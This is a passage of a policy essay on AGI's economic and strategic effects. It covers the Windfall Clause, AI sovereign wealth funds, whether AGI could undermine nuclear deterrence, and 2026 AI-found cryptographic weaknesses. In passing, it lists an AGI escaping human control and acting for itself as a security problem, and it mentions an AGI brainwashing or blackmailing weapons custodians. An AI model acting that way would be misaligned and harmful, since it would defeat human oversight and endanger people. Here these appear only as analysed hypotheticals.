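Moving profits to a subsidiary is easier to prevent, because the clause can count the worldwide profits of the whole corporate group, whereas tax authorities often have to wait until the money is brought back into the country. Paying everything out as dividends first would be illegal, because a company must set aside what it owes before it pays shareholders.

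Selling the technology is harder to deal with. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would itself count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing by selling for less than the technology's full value. This argument works once the windfall is certain, but not while it is only a possibility. Suppose a company's research has a 4 percent chance of producing a $3 trillion windfall. A buyer that has not signed the clause could pay up to the research's expected value, $120 billion. The seller could owe nothing on that sum under the schedule, and the buyer would never have to share the windfall. An English court would not undo the sale if the buyer had acted in good faith.

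### When the gains never appear as profit

A company can also keep its profits low legitimately, by reinvesting its income. If AGI made new factories and data centres extremely productive, the company might spend almost all its income on building more of them, and would owe little while its power grew. Basing the payments on the company's market value would avoid this, although the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. Promising shares would also avoid the problem, since the recipients would own part of the growing business.

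Competition could have the same effect. Suppose AI services are worth $10 trillion a year to their users, but price cuts leave three rival companies with profits of $400 billion each. Each company would owe 1 percent of the $272 billion it earned above the first threshold, or about $2.7 billion. Nearly all the gains would go to users through low prices, and the three companies would owe about $8 billion in total under the clause.

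O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause for a market dominated by one or a few companies, and they say other policies should deal with other cases. If competition kept prices low, the benefits would spread widely and there would be less need for the clause. But cheap AI is not much help to somebody who has lost a job to it and has no other income.

Governments might also tax or seize the gains before the company could distribute them. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a well-designed global tax replace the company's obligation, perhaps with an independent body to decide which taxes qualify. They prefer the clause to an ordinary national tax because it can pay people in every country, while a national tax mainly benefits the country that collects it. They also hope that foreign protests would discourage a government from seizing a company that had promised to share its profits worldwide.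 Protests seem unlikely to stop a government that believes its security depends on AGI, and in The New '90s the US government takes control of development.

### Profit caps and public wealth funds

No leading AI company is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI, which helped fund the Oxford report, had the closest arrangement. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to its nonprofit parent. OpenAI dropped the cap when it reorganised in October 2025, and investors now hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company, with a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

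In 2026 the American debate moved from voluntary promises to public ownership. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the major AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund (Hale, 2026, *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*). The fund would hold about $7 trillion in shares, according to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026). President Trump has also said that the public should get a cut of the AI boom (Hembree, 2026, *Who Gets the AI Money?*).

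Nearly seven in ten Americans support a compulsory transfer from AI companies, Diamant (2026) reports in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows*. Most support taking half the companies' stock, according to Tilo (2026) in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*.

Public shares avoid several weaknesses of the Windfall Clause. They gain value even if a company reports no profit, and the public would own them before anyone knew which company had won. They also cost the existing owners far more. O'Keefe and colleagues expected that if an American government took shares this way, the owners could sue for compensation. Cameron objects that AI companies are too different from the businesses that usually finance sovereign wealth funds, like Norway's oil industry. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman,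 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI could themselves want such a fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

Sanders's fund would belong to Americans, who make up about 4 percent of the world's people, so other countries would need something of their own. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British member of parliament Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund to help pay for building AI and share the resulting wealth. A country with little money to invest could not easily do the same, and would depend on an international scheme such as the Windfall Clause.

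### Countries without frontier AI

The early gains from AI are going to a small number of countries. In the IMF's October 2026 outlook, 32 countries account for 95 percent of global growth, compared with 54 in April, as Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reports. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. Growth in developing and emerging economies more exposed to high energy prices is expected to fall from 4.5 percent in 2025 to 3.7 percent in 2026.

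AI is only part of the explanation. The war with Iran raised oil and gas prices, which hurt many of the countries that have no AI industry. But the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* found that demand for AI was helping countries in the technology supply chain. The World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026* reports that AI goods have been a major driver of trade and that a handful of economies made most of the export gains.

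The longer-term worry for poorer countries is that cheap labour will stop attracting investment. Many countries have industrialised this way, and O'Keefe and colleagues feared that AI would close off the route. An official at UNCTAD, the UN's trade agency, said in October that low labour costs and other traditional concerns now drive only a fraction of companies' investment, according to Global Issues' *Global trade reaches record $35 trillion despite conflicts* (2026). Value is moving instead into AI, chips and other industries that are hard to enter.

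Rich countries can fall behind too. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) estimate that Europe has only 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its companies' models are 6 to 12 months behind the best. They fear that Europe will have to choose between relying heavily on foreign AI and losing economic and strategic importance.

These figures mostly show who profits from building AI, but the benefits of using it could spread more widely. However, if the feedback loops in Sytsma's model kept the leader's economy growing faster than the others, the income gap might still widen even if the others had cheap access to the leader's AI.

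### How an unshared windfall could cause conflict

Inside the winning country, trouble could start with people who lose their jobs while shareholders become very rich. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, estimates that AI will eventually affect about 40 percent of jobs worldwide, improving some and eliminating others. O'Keefe and colleagues expect mass unemployment to create pressure for drastic measures, including the seizure of AI companies, which would have enormous resources to resist. Regular payments could insure people who can no longer find work and make them less likely to support a violent or destructive response.

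Other countries have fewer peaceful options, because they cannot simply tax an American company's worldwide profits. They could tax its local sales, seize its data centres on their territory, steal its models or turn to a Chinese supplier. Each would give the United States a reason to retaliate. In an earlier paper, also called *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggest that sharing the benefits internationally could reduce hostile competition for them.

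The Windfall Clause would probably do least to ease the most dangerous rivalry, between the United States and China. If the $267.5 billion in the example above went equally to everyone on Earth, China would receive about $45 billion a year, or 0.2 percent of its output. That is poor compensation for permanent military inferiority, which drives China to risk war in Mushroom Cloud Computing. In a very poor country, where people might live on $600 a year, the same payment per person would raise incomes by about 5 percent. But the clause shares profits without sharing control of the AI, so a government that relied on the money would have to worry that the company or Washington could stop the payments.

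## Whether AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence

No matter how rich or well armed a country becomes, it can't safely invade a rival that could destroy its cities in return. A lead in AGI would therefore let a country dominate other nuclear powers only if that lead could keep them from retaliating. The closest precedent is 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

### The American nuclear monopoly

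In a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, the historian Michael Gordin dated the American nuclear monopoly from the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, a little over four years. The American stockpile was tiny for most of that time. The table shows the Department of Energy's official figures beside the higher estimates in *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* by NRDC, an American environmental group.

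| Year | Bombs (official) | Bombs (NRDC) | Total explosive power in megatons (official) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |

The United States would have struggled to use even these. Until mid-1948 it had only 30 to 35 bombers that could carry atomic bombs, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a scholarly history of the monopoly. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack, half the runs missed by more than 10,100 feet (about three kilometres), too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy the target.

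The Soviet Union had about 175 army divisions, and American planners thought it could overrun continental Europe within six months. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, a military committee concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the country.

Stalin was still cautious. He asked for an occupation zone in Japan but dropped the request when President Truman refused. Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed date of March 1946 but left by May, and Moscow gave up its demand for control of the Turkish Straits after Washington and London backed Turkey. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this restraint partly to Soviet leaders' private fear that any war would turn nuclear. They also had a devastated country to rebuild, so they might have avoided war even without the bomb.

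On other matters, the monopoly may have made Stalin harder to bargain with. Holloway recounts that Stalin adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness" because he thought concessions would invite more pressure. American negotiators had hoped the Soviet side would be more pliable at the London conference of September 1945, but it was tougher. Talks on international control of atomic energy failed, and the Soviet bomb project went ahead.

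In June 1948 Stalin cut off the land routes to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a warning, though none of them could carry an atomic bomb. The Western powers supplied the city by air, and Stalin accepted defeat rather than start a war.

George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly*, which Blackwell reviews in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, is about why the United States didn't attack while only it had the bomb. One of Quester's answers, quoted in the online discussion *USA Declares Nuclear Monopoly After WWII*, is that the people who most feared Moscow also wanted a bigger arsenal before threatening it. They thought they had time, because the CIA's probable date for a Soviet test was several years later than the actual one.

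American leaders also doubted that the public would tolerate a surprise attack, and they didn't want to be the aggressors in another world war. Few people could have judged the odds that such an attack would succeed. In a 1949 speech described in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon complained that almost nobody knew whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs".

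An AGI monopoly might turn into usable power faster than the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s did. The United States took years to build up its stockpile of bombs, whereas a company can copy a finished model onto as many chips as it has. But the obvious rivals of an American AGI project already have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked during the American monopoly.

### Five problems and the wonder weapon

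Jim Mitre told the US Senate in March 2025 that AGI would pose five hard problems for national security. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, and the five are:

1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive military capability.
2. Systemic shifts. As armed forces adopt AGI, it could change what wins wars, for example by making forces easier to find than to hide.
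3. Empowered non-experts. AGI could coach amateurs through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
4. Artificial entities. An AGI could escape human control and act for itself.
5. Instability. The race to build AGI could lead to conflict, whatever AGI turns out to be able to do.

The threat to deterrence comes mainly from wonder weapons. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the enemy could not strike back through cyberspace. He asked the senators to imagine a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

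Preventing nuclear retaliation by cyberattack would be harder. Many of the computers that control nuclear weapons are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks AGI would have no reliable way to cross such a gap. He adds that Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and still hasn't disabled the country.

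Air gaps can fail, as one did when the Stuxnet worm wrecked centrifuges in an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection. But an attacker would need that kind of success everywhere at once. The political scientist James Fearon points out in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the victim could also repair its command systems later. Because the damage would be temporary, the attacker would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the government.

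Superhuman planning is another possible wonder weapon. Weisiger objects that armies make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist loses much of the time. Suppose a defender can guard only one of two mountain passes and chooses by tossing a coin. No attacker, however clever, can expect to pick the unguarded pass more than half the time. Germany conquered France in 1940 by misleading the Allies about where its main attack would come. An AGI might have found the same plan, but it would still have been a gamble, because the Allies could have encircled the German army if they had realised the deception sooner.

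An AGI could also react much faster than a human commander. It might overwhelm local defences with swarms of drones, or watch a battlefield so closely that nothing on it could hide. But in Ukraine, as Weisiger points out, each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and even simple netting. Modern firepower also destroys equipment so quickly that an army run by AGI would need constant replacements, so factory output would limit what the AGI's speed could achieve. AI well short of AGI would also provide much of the benefit of speed.

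These limits are convincing for the first months after a breakthrough. They would matter less if automated factories began doubling their output every year, as in the industrial explosion Davidson and Hadshar describe. Even then, Fearon expects better surveillance and targeting to help defenders more, because attackers have to cross open ground.

Drones have already struck nuclear forces. In a 2025 operation called Spider's Web, Ukraine used 117 small drones to attack strategic bombers deep inside Russia. Some reports put the losses at dozens of aircraft, while Moscow admitted to only a handful, according to TIME's *Ukraine Just Demonstrated What AGI War Could Look Like*. But bombers parked on an airfield are among the easiest nuclear forces to find.

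### What a disarming strike would need

Nuclear powers keep several kinds of weapon in many places so that some will survive any attack. To disarm one of the larger powers, an attacker would have to:

- find every missile submarine at sea and every mobile launcher on land
- destroy them almost simultaneously, along with the bombers and underground silos
- disable the command systems before they could carry an order to retaliate
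- intercept any missiles that the survivors launched.

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, gave three reasons in a March 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours: radar hardly works through seawater, background noise drowns out a modern submarine, and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

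AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that search for wakes on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also describes satellites that scan the sea with lasers and can detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow each submarine the satellites found.

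The defender often has cheap countermeasures. It could play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its real submarines in well-guarded waters near home. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy vessel could hunt them.

Mobile launchers, which China and Russia drive around on large trucks, look more vulnerable. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at searching such data. If AI narrowed the area where a launcher could be, an attacker would also need fewer warheads to bombard it. The defender could hide launchers in tunnels, cover roads with netting or build dummy trucks. In a crisis, it could shoot down the satellites.

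Time would be short. Many nuclear powers plan to launch their missiles when sensors detect an attack, before any warhead lands. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes.

A cyberattack on command systems might delay the response, but the American network alone has more than 150 systems, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. Fearon suggests protecting radio orders with printed tables of random codes as well as encryption, because the tables would still work if an AI broke the encryption. That possibility became less far-fetched in 2026, when AI found real weaknesses in cryptography.

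Even completely disabling the command network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

### Why a 99 percent defence is not enough

The attacker's last protection would be missile defence, which would have to track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and tell warheads from decoys. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

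Suppose an attacker has a far better system than that. Its first strike destroys everything except one submarine with 200 warheads, about the most a submarine can carry. Its defence has a 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others. On average, 200 × 0.01 = 2 warheads get through. The chance that none does is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If each warhead is aimed at a city, the attacker therefore has an 87 percent chance of losing at least one city. To have a 99 percent chance of stopping all 200, it would need a defence that missed only about one warhead in 20,000.

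In practice, failures would probably be linked, since a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool them all. In the extreme case, the whole defence works perfectly 99 percent of the time and fails completely 1 percent of the time. An average of two warheads would still get through, but the attacker would have a 99 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 percent chance of being hit by all 200. The attacker could not learn from tests against its own missiles how the system would cope with an enemy's new decoys.

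Small chances of failure also add up in the search for submarines. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each, the attacker has only about a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten. If every surviving submarine then fires 200 warheads, the missile defence, with its 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead, raises the chance that none lands to only about 64 percent.

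The defence would still greatly reduce the number of deaths, but nuclear strategists disagree about how much that matters. In the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, losing even a few cities is unacceptable, so a country gains little by being able to destroy 90 percent of its enemy's weapons. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, think that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. They also think a country's threats are more believable if it can limit its losses.

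If they are right, AGI could increase its owner's power over a nuclear rival without making a disarming strike safe. The attacker in the example would be mad to start a war for a small gain, but its rival could no longer be sure that the attacker would back down in a serious crisis.

### Why Fearon expects deterrence to survive

Fearon argues that a nuclear power could keep its ability to retaliate even if only its enemy had AGI. The country without AGI could build more decoys, disconnect more computers and choose its movements at random. If missile defence became nearly perfect, it could stop relying on missiles and smuggle small bombs into enemy cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because of American missile defences. Fearon accepts that such measures would be costly and dangerous. Hiding bombs in major cities might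 preserve deterrence but make a nuclear explosion much more likely.

He also thinks no leader could have much confidence in a disarming strike, because it would involve thousands of uncertain steps and nobody could rehearse it against the real enemy. Edward Geist of RAND argues that combining all the sensor data in time might be computationally impossible even for a superintelligence. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding, by acting as a "fog of war machine" that produces better deceptions.

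A country cannot test a whole strike in advance, but it can test some parts of it. A navy could use AI to predict where a rival's submarines were and secretly check some of the predictions at sea. For parts of the Cold War, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realise. Years of correct predictions might give a president more confidence than Fearon expects. Lalwani doubts that any president would simply trust an AI to locate every Chinese weapon, because it would also have to detect every deception with certainty.

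Fearon thinks economic and conventional military strength have limited power as long as retaliation remains possible. He compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. A country with AGI would therefore be unlikely to conquer a nuclear rival, though it might seize less important territory. Fearon also allows that China could use AGI to target American forces more effectively at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

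Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach a similar conclusion about gradual progress but are less sure about a sudden breakthrough. They told 80,000 Hours that the outcome depends on whether AI gives one side new military options faster than the other can adapt. If it does, there could be a "window of vulnerability" of months or years. Rivals would see a new fleet of satellites or a network of ocean sensors being built, but they might not notice if an AI suddenly got much better at analysing data the United States already had.

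Armed forces are slow to adopt new technology, which would shorten any such window. Winter-Levy adds that technological superiority didn't bring the United States victory in Vietnam or against the Taliban. Those wars are weak evidence here, because the United States was trying to decide who governed another country, whereas a state that had disarmed its nuclear rival could threaten to destroy that rival. The US nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is a better comparison, and it gave Truman limited influence over Stalin.

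### The case that AGI could break deterrence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for the opposite view in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He compares the advantage from superintelligence to the technological lead that helped an American-led coalition crush Iraq's army in 1991. He thinks this advantage could be decisive even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors might locate nuclear-armed submarines and swarms of tiny drones might sabotage an arsenal before anyone could fire it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list the essay among claims that sole possession of powerful AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage, and call the capabilities involved speculative.

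The 1991 Gulf War shows how much a technological lead can matter in conventional war. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is weak evidence of whether the coalition would have attacked a country that could retaliate with them. The argument that AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence therefore depends on the sensors and drones, and the drones would have to reach weapons deep underwater and underground as well as those on airfields.

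Pimpale makes a more detailed case, based on cost. He argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, a country can defeat its enemy's missile defence by building more missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, defence would become cheaper than attack. A country with a large AI lead could then afford thousands of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, while its rival still paid the old price for every new missile. Pimpale thinks this could happen by the mid-2030s.

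Pimpale's forecast that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper doesn't quite support a fall in the interceptor's price from $10 million to $100,000, which is a factor of 100. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and decoys are cheaper than either.

Even a tenfold fall in costs would be difficult. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, research and administration make up roughly half to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work at no cost, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. For a tenfold fall, the cost of making and launching the rockets would also have to drop by 70 to 80 percent. That may be possible for some parts. For example, a device that satellites use to navigate by the stars can cost $100,000, although its components cost a few thousand.

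Pimpale's argument is still a useful correction to Fearon's. Fearon lists many things a threatened country could do, but a poor country might not be able to afford enough of them if its rival's costs kept falling. Pimpale also thinks more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, reducing deaths in a first strike from millions to tens of thousands. That would weaken one of the moral objections that restrained earlier leaders.

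The hardest argument to assess is that a superintelligence could find a way to defeat nuclear deterrence that nobody has thought of. A military planner in 1937 who listed every way to destroy a city would have left out nuclear fission, because scientists had not discovered it yet. Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge this possibility, but their analysis mostly covers extensions of existing technology.

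Fearon compares arguments of this kind to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go along. If AGI could do anything that physics allows, he writes, no defence would make sense, and the only rational policy would be to destroy every AGI project immediately. This is a good reason not to base policy on the assumption that AGI would have unlimited powers, but it doesn't rule out surprises. Fearon has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons.

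A new discovery would probably still have to work against submarines, trucks, silos and bombers at once. It might also help the defender, since a superintelligence could invent new ways to hide weapons. A complete defeat of deterrence is therefore unlikely soon after a breakthrough, but it can't be ruled out, especially if AI kept improving for years while rivals had nothing comparable.

### How a false belief could start a war

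Leaders act on what they believe about their weapons, and they may be wrong. Mitre warned the Senate that perceptions of AGI could matter as much as the technology. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also distinguishes strategic reality from what leaders perceive.

A mistaken fear could turn a crisis into a war. Suppose a government rates the harm from starting a nuclear war at 90 and the harm from absorbing an enemy's first strike and then retaliating at 100. It gains little by going first, so it should strike only if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 90 percent. Now suppose it wrongly comes to believe that the enemy's AI has found its missiles. It would then expect an enemy first strike to leave it disarmed and at the enemy's mercy, a harm it rates at 180. Striking first now looks better whenever it thinks the chance of an attack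 is above 50 percent.

The calculation is the same whether or not the AI has found the missiles. Each side's fear can also increase the other's, as in any security dilemma, because its precautions look like preparations for an attack. Fearon considers mutual fear in a crisis a more likely cause of nuclear war than a planned first strike.

A frightened government may take other dangerous steps long before it considers an attack. It could launch on the first warning, let junior officers fire without orders from the capital, or drive its mobile launchers faster. These steps make its weapons harder to destroy but accidents more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that beliefs about technological progress affect the risks countries will take in using AI in their nuclear systems. A government that thought it was falling behind might automate its early-warning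 system before the software was reliable.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do and may guess badly. Patell and Guest report that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as evidence of American state power. A company's boast about its next model could alarm a foreign government in the same way, even if the American armed forces had no access to it. If that government expected to be helpless once the model was ready, it would have a motive for preventive war.

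American officials face a conflict between preparing for such weapons and calming fears about them. Mitre advises the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", which makes sense if a rival might find one first. Lalwani wants officials to speak carefully about the subject, because talk of winning a race to such a weapon could worsen nuclear competition.

Even a government that wanted to reassure its rival would find it difficult. A country that could track its rival's submarines would have good reason to keep this secret, so the rival would learn little from a denial. The rival also couldn't easily ask for help in checking whether its submarines were safe, because it would have to reveal how it hides them.

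## The cryptography discoveries of 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government and are keeping the methods secret. The discoveries are far smaller than the breakthroughs in RAND's scenarios, but AI did produce something of strategic value, and one government learned of it before its rivals.

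### What public-key cryptography protects

Ordinary encryption works only if both sides already share a secret key, which an online shop and a first-time customer do not. Public-key cryptography gives each side a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which stays secret. With these, two strangers can agree on a shared secret even if others are listening. The owner of a private key can also use it to sign messages or software, and anyone can check the signature. Everyday uses include bank logins, phone calls and chats, as Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

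The protection comes from calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone who could recover the primes could work out the private key. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer starts from a point on a curve and adds it to itself a secret number of times. The resulting point is public, but nobody has published a quick way to recover the secret number from it.

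A large enough quantum computer could undo both calculations. Segal's *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* reports the common assumption that such machines may arrive in five to ten years. The American standards agency, NIST, has therefore issued "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics.

If only one state could break today's public-key systems, it could read messages it had recorded years earlier. It could also pose as a bank or a ministry, or forge the signature on a software update to get its own code onto a rival's computers. It would have to be careful, because an obvious attack might reveal this ability and lead its victims to change their systems. Most modern web connections create a fresh key each time, so a state with a slow and expensive method would also have to choose its targets.

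### How the discoveries became public

On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged that the attack posed no practical threat. The same day, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Chen feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to the extract in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026).

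On 2 December the NSA, the American agency that makes and breaks codes, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use. In a second statement that day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA said the advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the call to switch.

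Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the warning was about a new and valid discovery concerning algorithms other than those in Anthropic's published paper. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that the warning was not about the paper, correcting a common assumption.

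Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that they had found the weaknesses. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, so fixing one faulty program would not be enough. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

### What might be broken

Neither the companies nor the governments have named the affected algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used cryptography library, tried to infer them from the NSA's guidance. He noticed that the NSA wanted operators to find and replace 256-bit elliptic curves but would still accept a larger curve and RSA for some purposes. He concluded that the 256-bit curves, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

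Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified the larger curve and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. The new list might therefore have been the same without any discovery. This weakens Valsorda's argument considerably, but other evidence supports it. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him that P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, was broken, and the Financial Times reported that RSA was unaffected.

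Cryptographers may call a curve broken even when attacking it is still impractical. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A network doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. If a new method cut the work to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the same network would still need 40,000 years. At 2⁸⁰ steps, it would need two weeks. Whitehouse expects exploitation to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals. This suggests an attack would be expensive, but a state might still be able to carry one out.

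### Who knew first

The public record gives the order in which people learned of the discoveries, but few dates.

| Who | What they learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | The weaknesses and the methods for finding them | "In recent months"; they give no dates |
| US government | The companies' reports | "Promptly" after the discoveries |
| Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | The contents of a confidential briefing | By 2 December |
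| NCSC | That the discovery was new and valid, through classified American channels | By 3 December |
| Public | That some cryptography now in use was affected | 2 December |
| Public | That Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses separately | 5 December |

The US government may have known about the problem long before the companies did. Wang (2026) suspects this in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, because the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list for top-secret information in 2015. If Wang is right, the United States and its closest intelligence partners could have been reading selected internet traffic for a decade. Whitehouse's statement that the discovery is new counts against this theory, though an agency might keep such a secret even from an ally. The NSA could also have dropped P-256 because it preferred larger keys out of caution.

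In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) says that only people with access to classified information can settle the matter. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws or keep them for spying. Soghoian thinks the process favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. If the NSA did have such an attack for ten years, it may have gained a great deal of intelligence, but the attack plainly did not let the United States dominate the world.

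### How long could one country keep such a secret?

Two companies made discoveries separately, which is evidence against a long monopoly, but they did not say in their statement that they had found the same weakness. If the weakness was the same, neither company could have kept the method from the other through secrecy. If they found different weaknesses, each might still be the only one with its method, though a third laboratory would then have a better chance of finding another weakness. Both companies are American and have far more computing power than their Chinese rivals, so their success doesn't show that a Chinese laboratory could have done the same.

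Anthropic and OpenAI expect others to follow. They point out that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The announcements may help those adversaries, who now know that AI can find weaknesses of this kind and, if Valsorda is right, roughly where to look. A stolen description of the method would help them more, and would be much easier to smuggle out than a whole AI model.

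Rivals could catch up before most organisations have protected themselves. Open models trail the best released ones by about four months, but the companies used unreleased models, so the lag may be longer. If a follower needs eight months and the discoveries date from October, it would have a comparable model in June 2027, just as Anthropic and OpenAI finish upgrading their own systems. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, and the NCSC has not changed it. NIST plans to publish a faster timetable for retiring the older American standards.

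The early warning still gave Washington an advantage. The NSA both spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, and it could use the companies' report for both. The government reduced what it could gain from reading future messages by telling everyone to switch to new algorithms. But switching can't protect messages already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are storing encrypted data to read later, and nothing prevents American agencies from doing the same.

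China might be exposed as well. Its national public-key standard, SM2, uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, but nobody without access to the secret knows whether the weakness extends to that curve. China has also been preparing for quantum computers. ChinaTechNews' *China Counterattacks Western Quantum Threats With New Open-Source Cryptography Engine* (2026) reports that in August, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a state consortium led by China Telecom launched PQMagic, a project to build post-quantum software for power grids, banks and telecommunications.

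Two companies had the advantage before any government did. They could have sold the methods, published them or kept quiet, but they chose to consult American officials on what to disclose and when. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that the leading AI companies had committed to responsible conduct in a "White House Accord". A company in another country, or one on worse terms with its government, might behave differently.

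### Disruption without an attack

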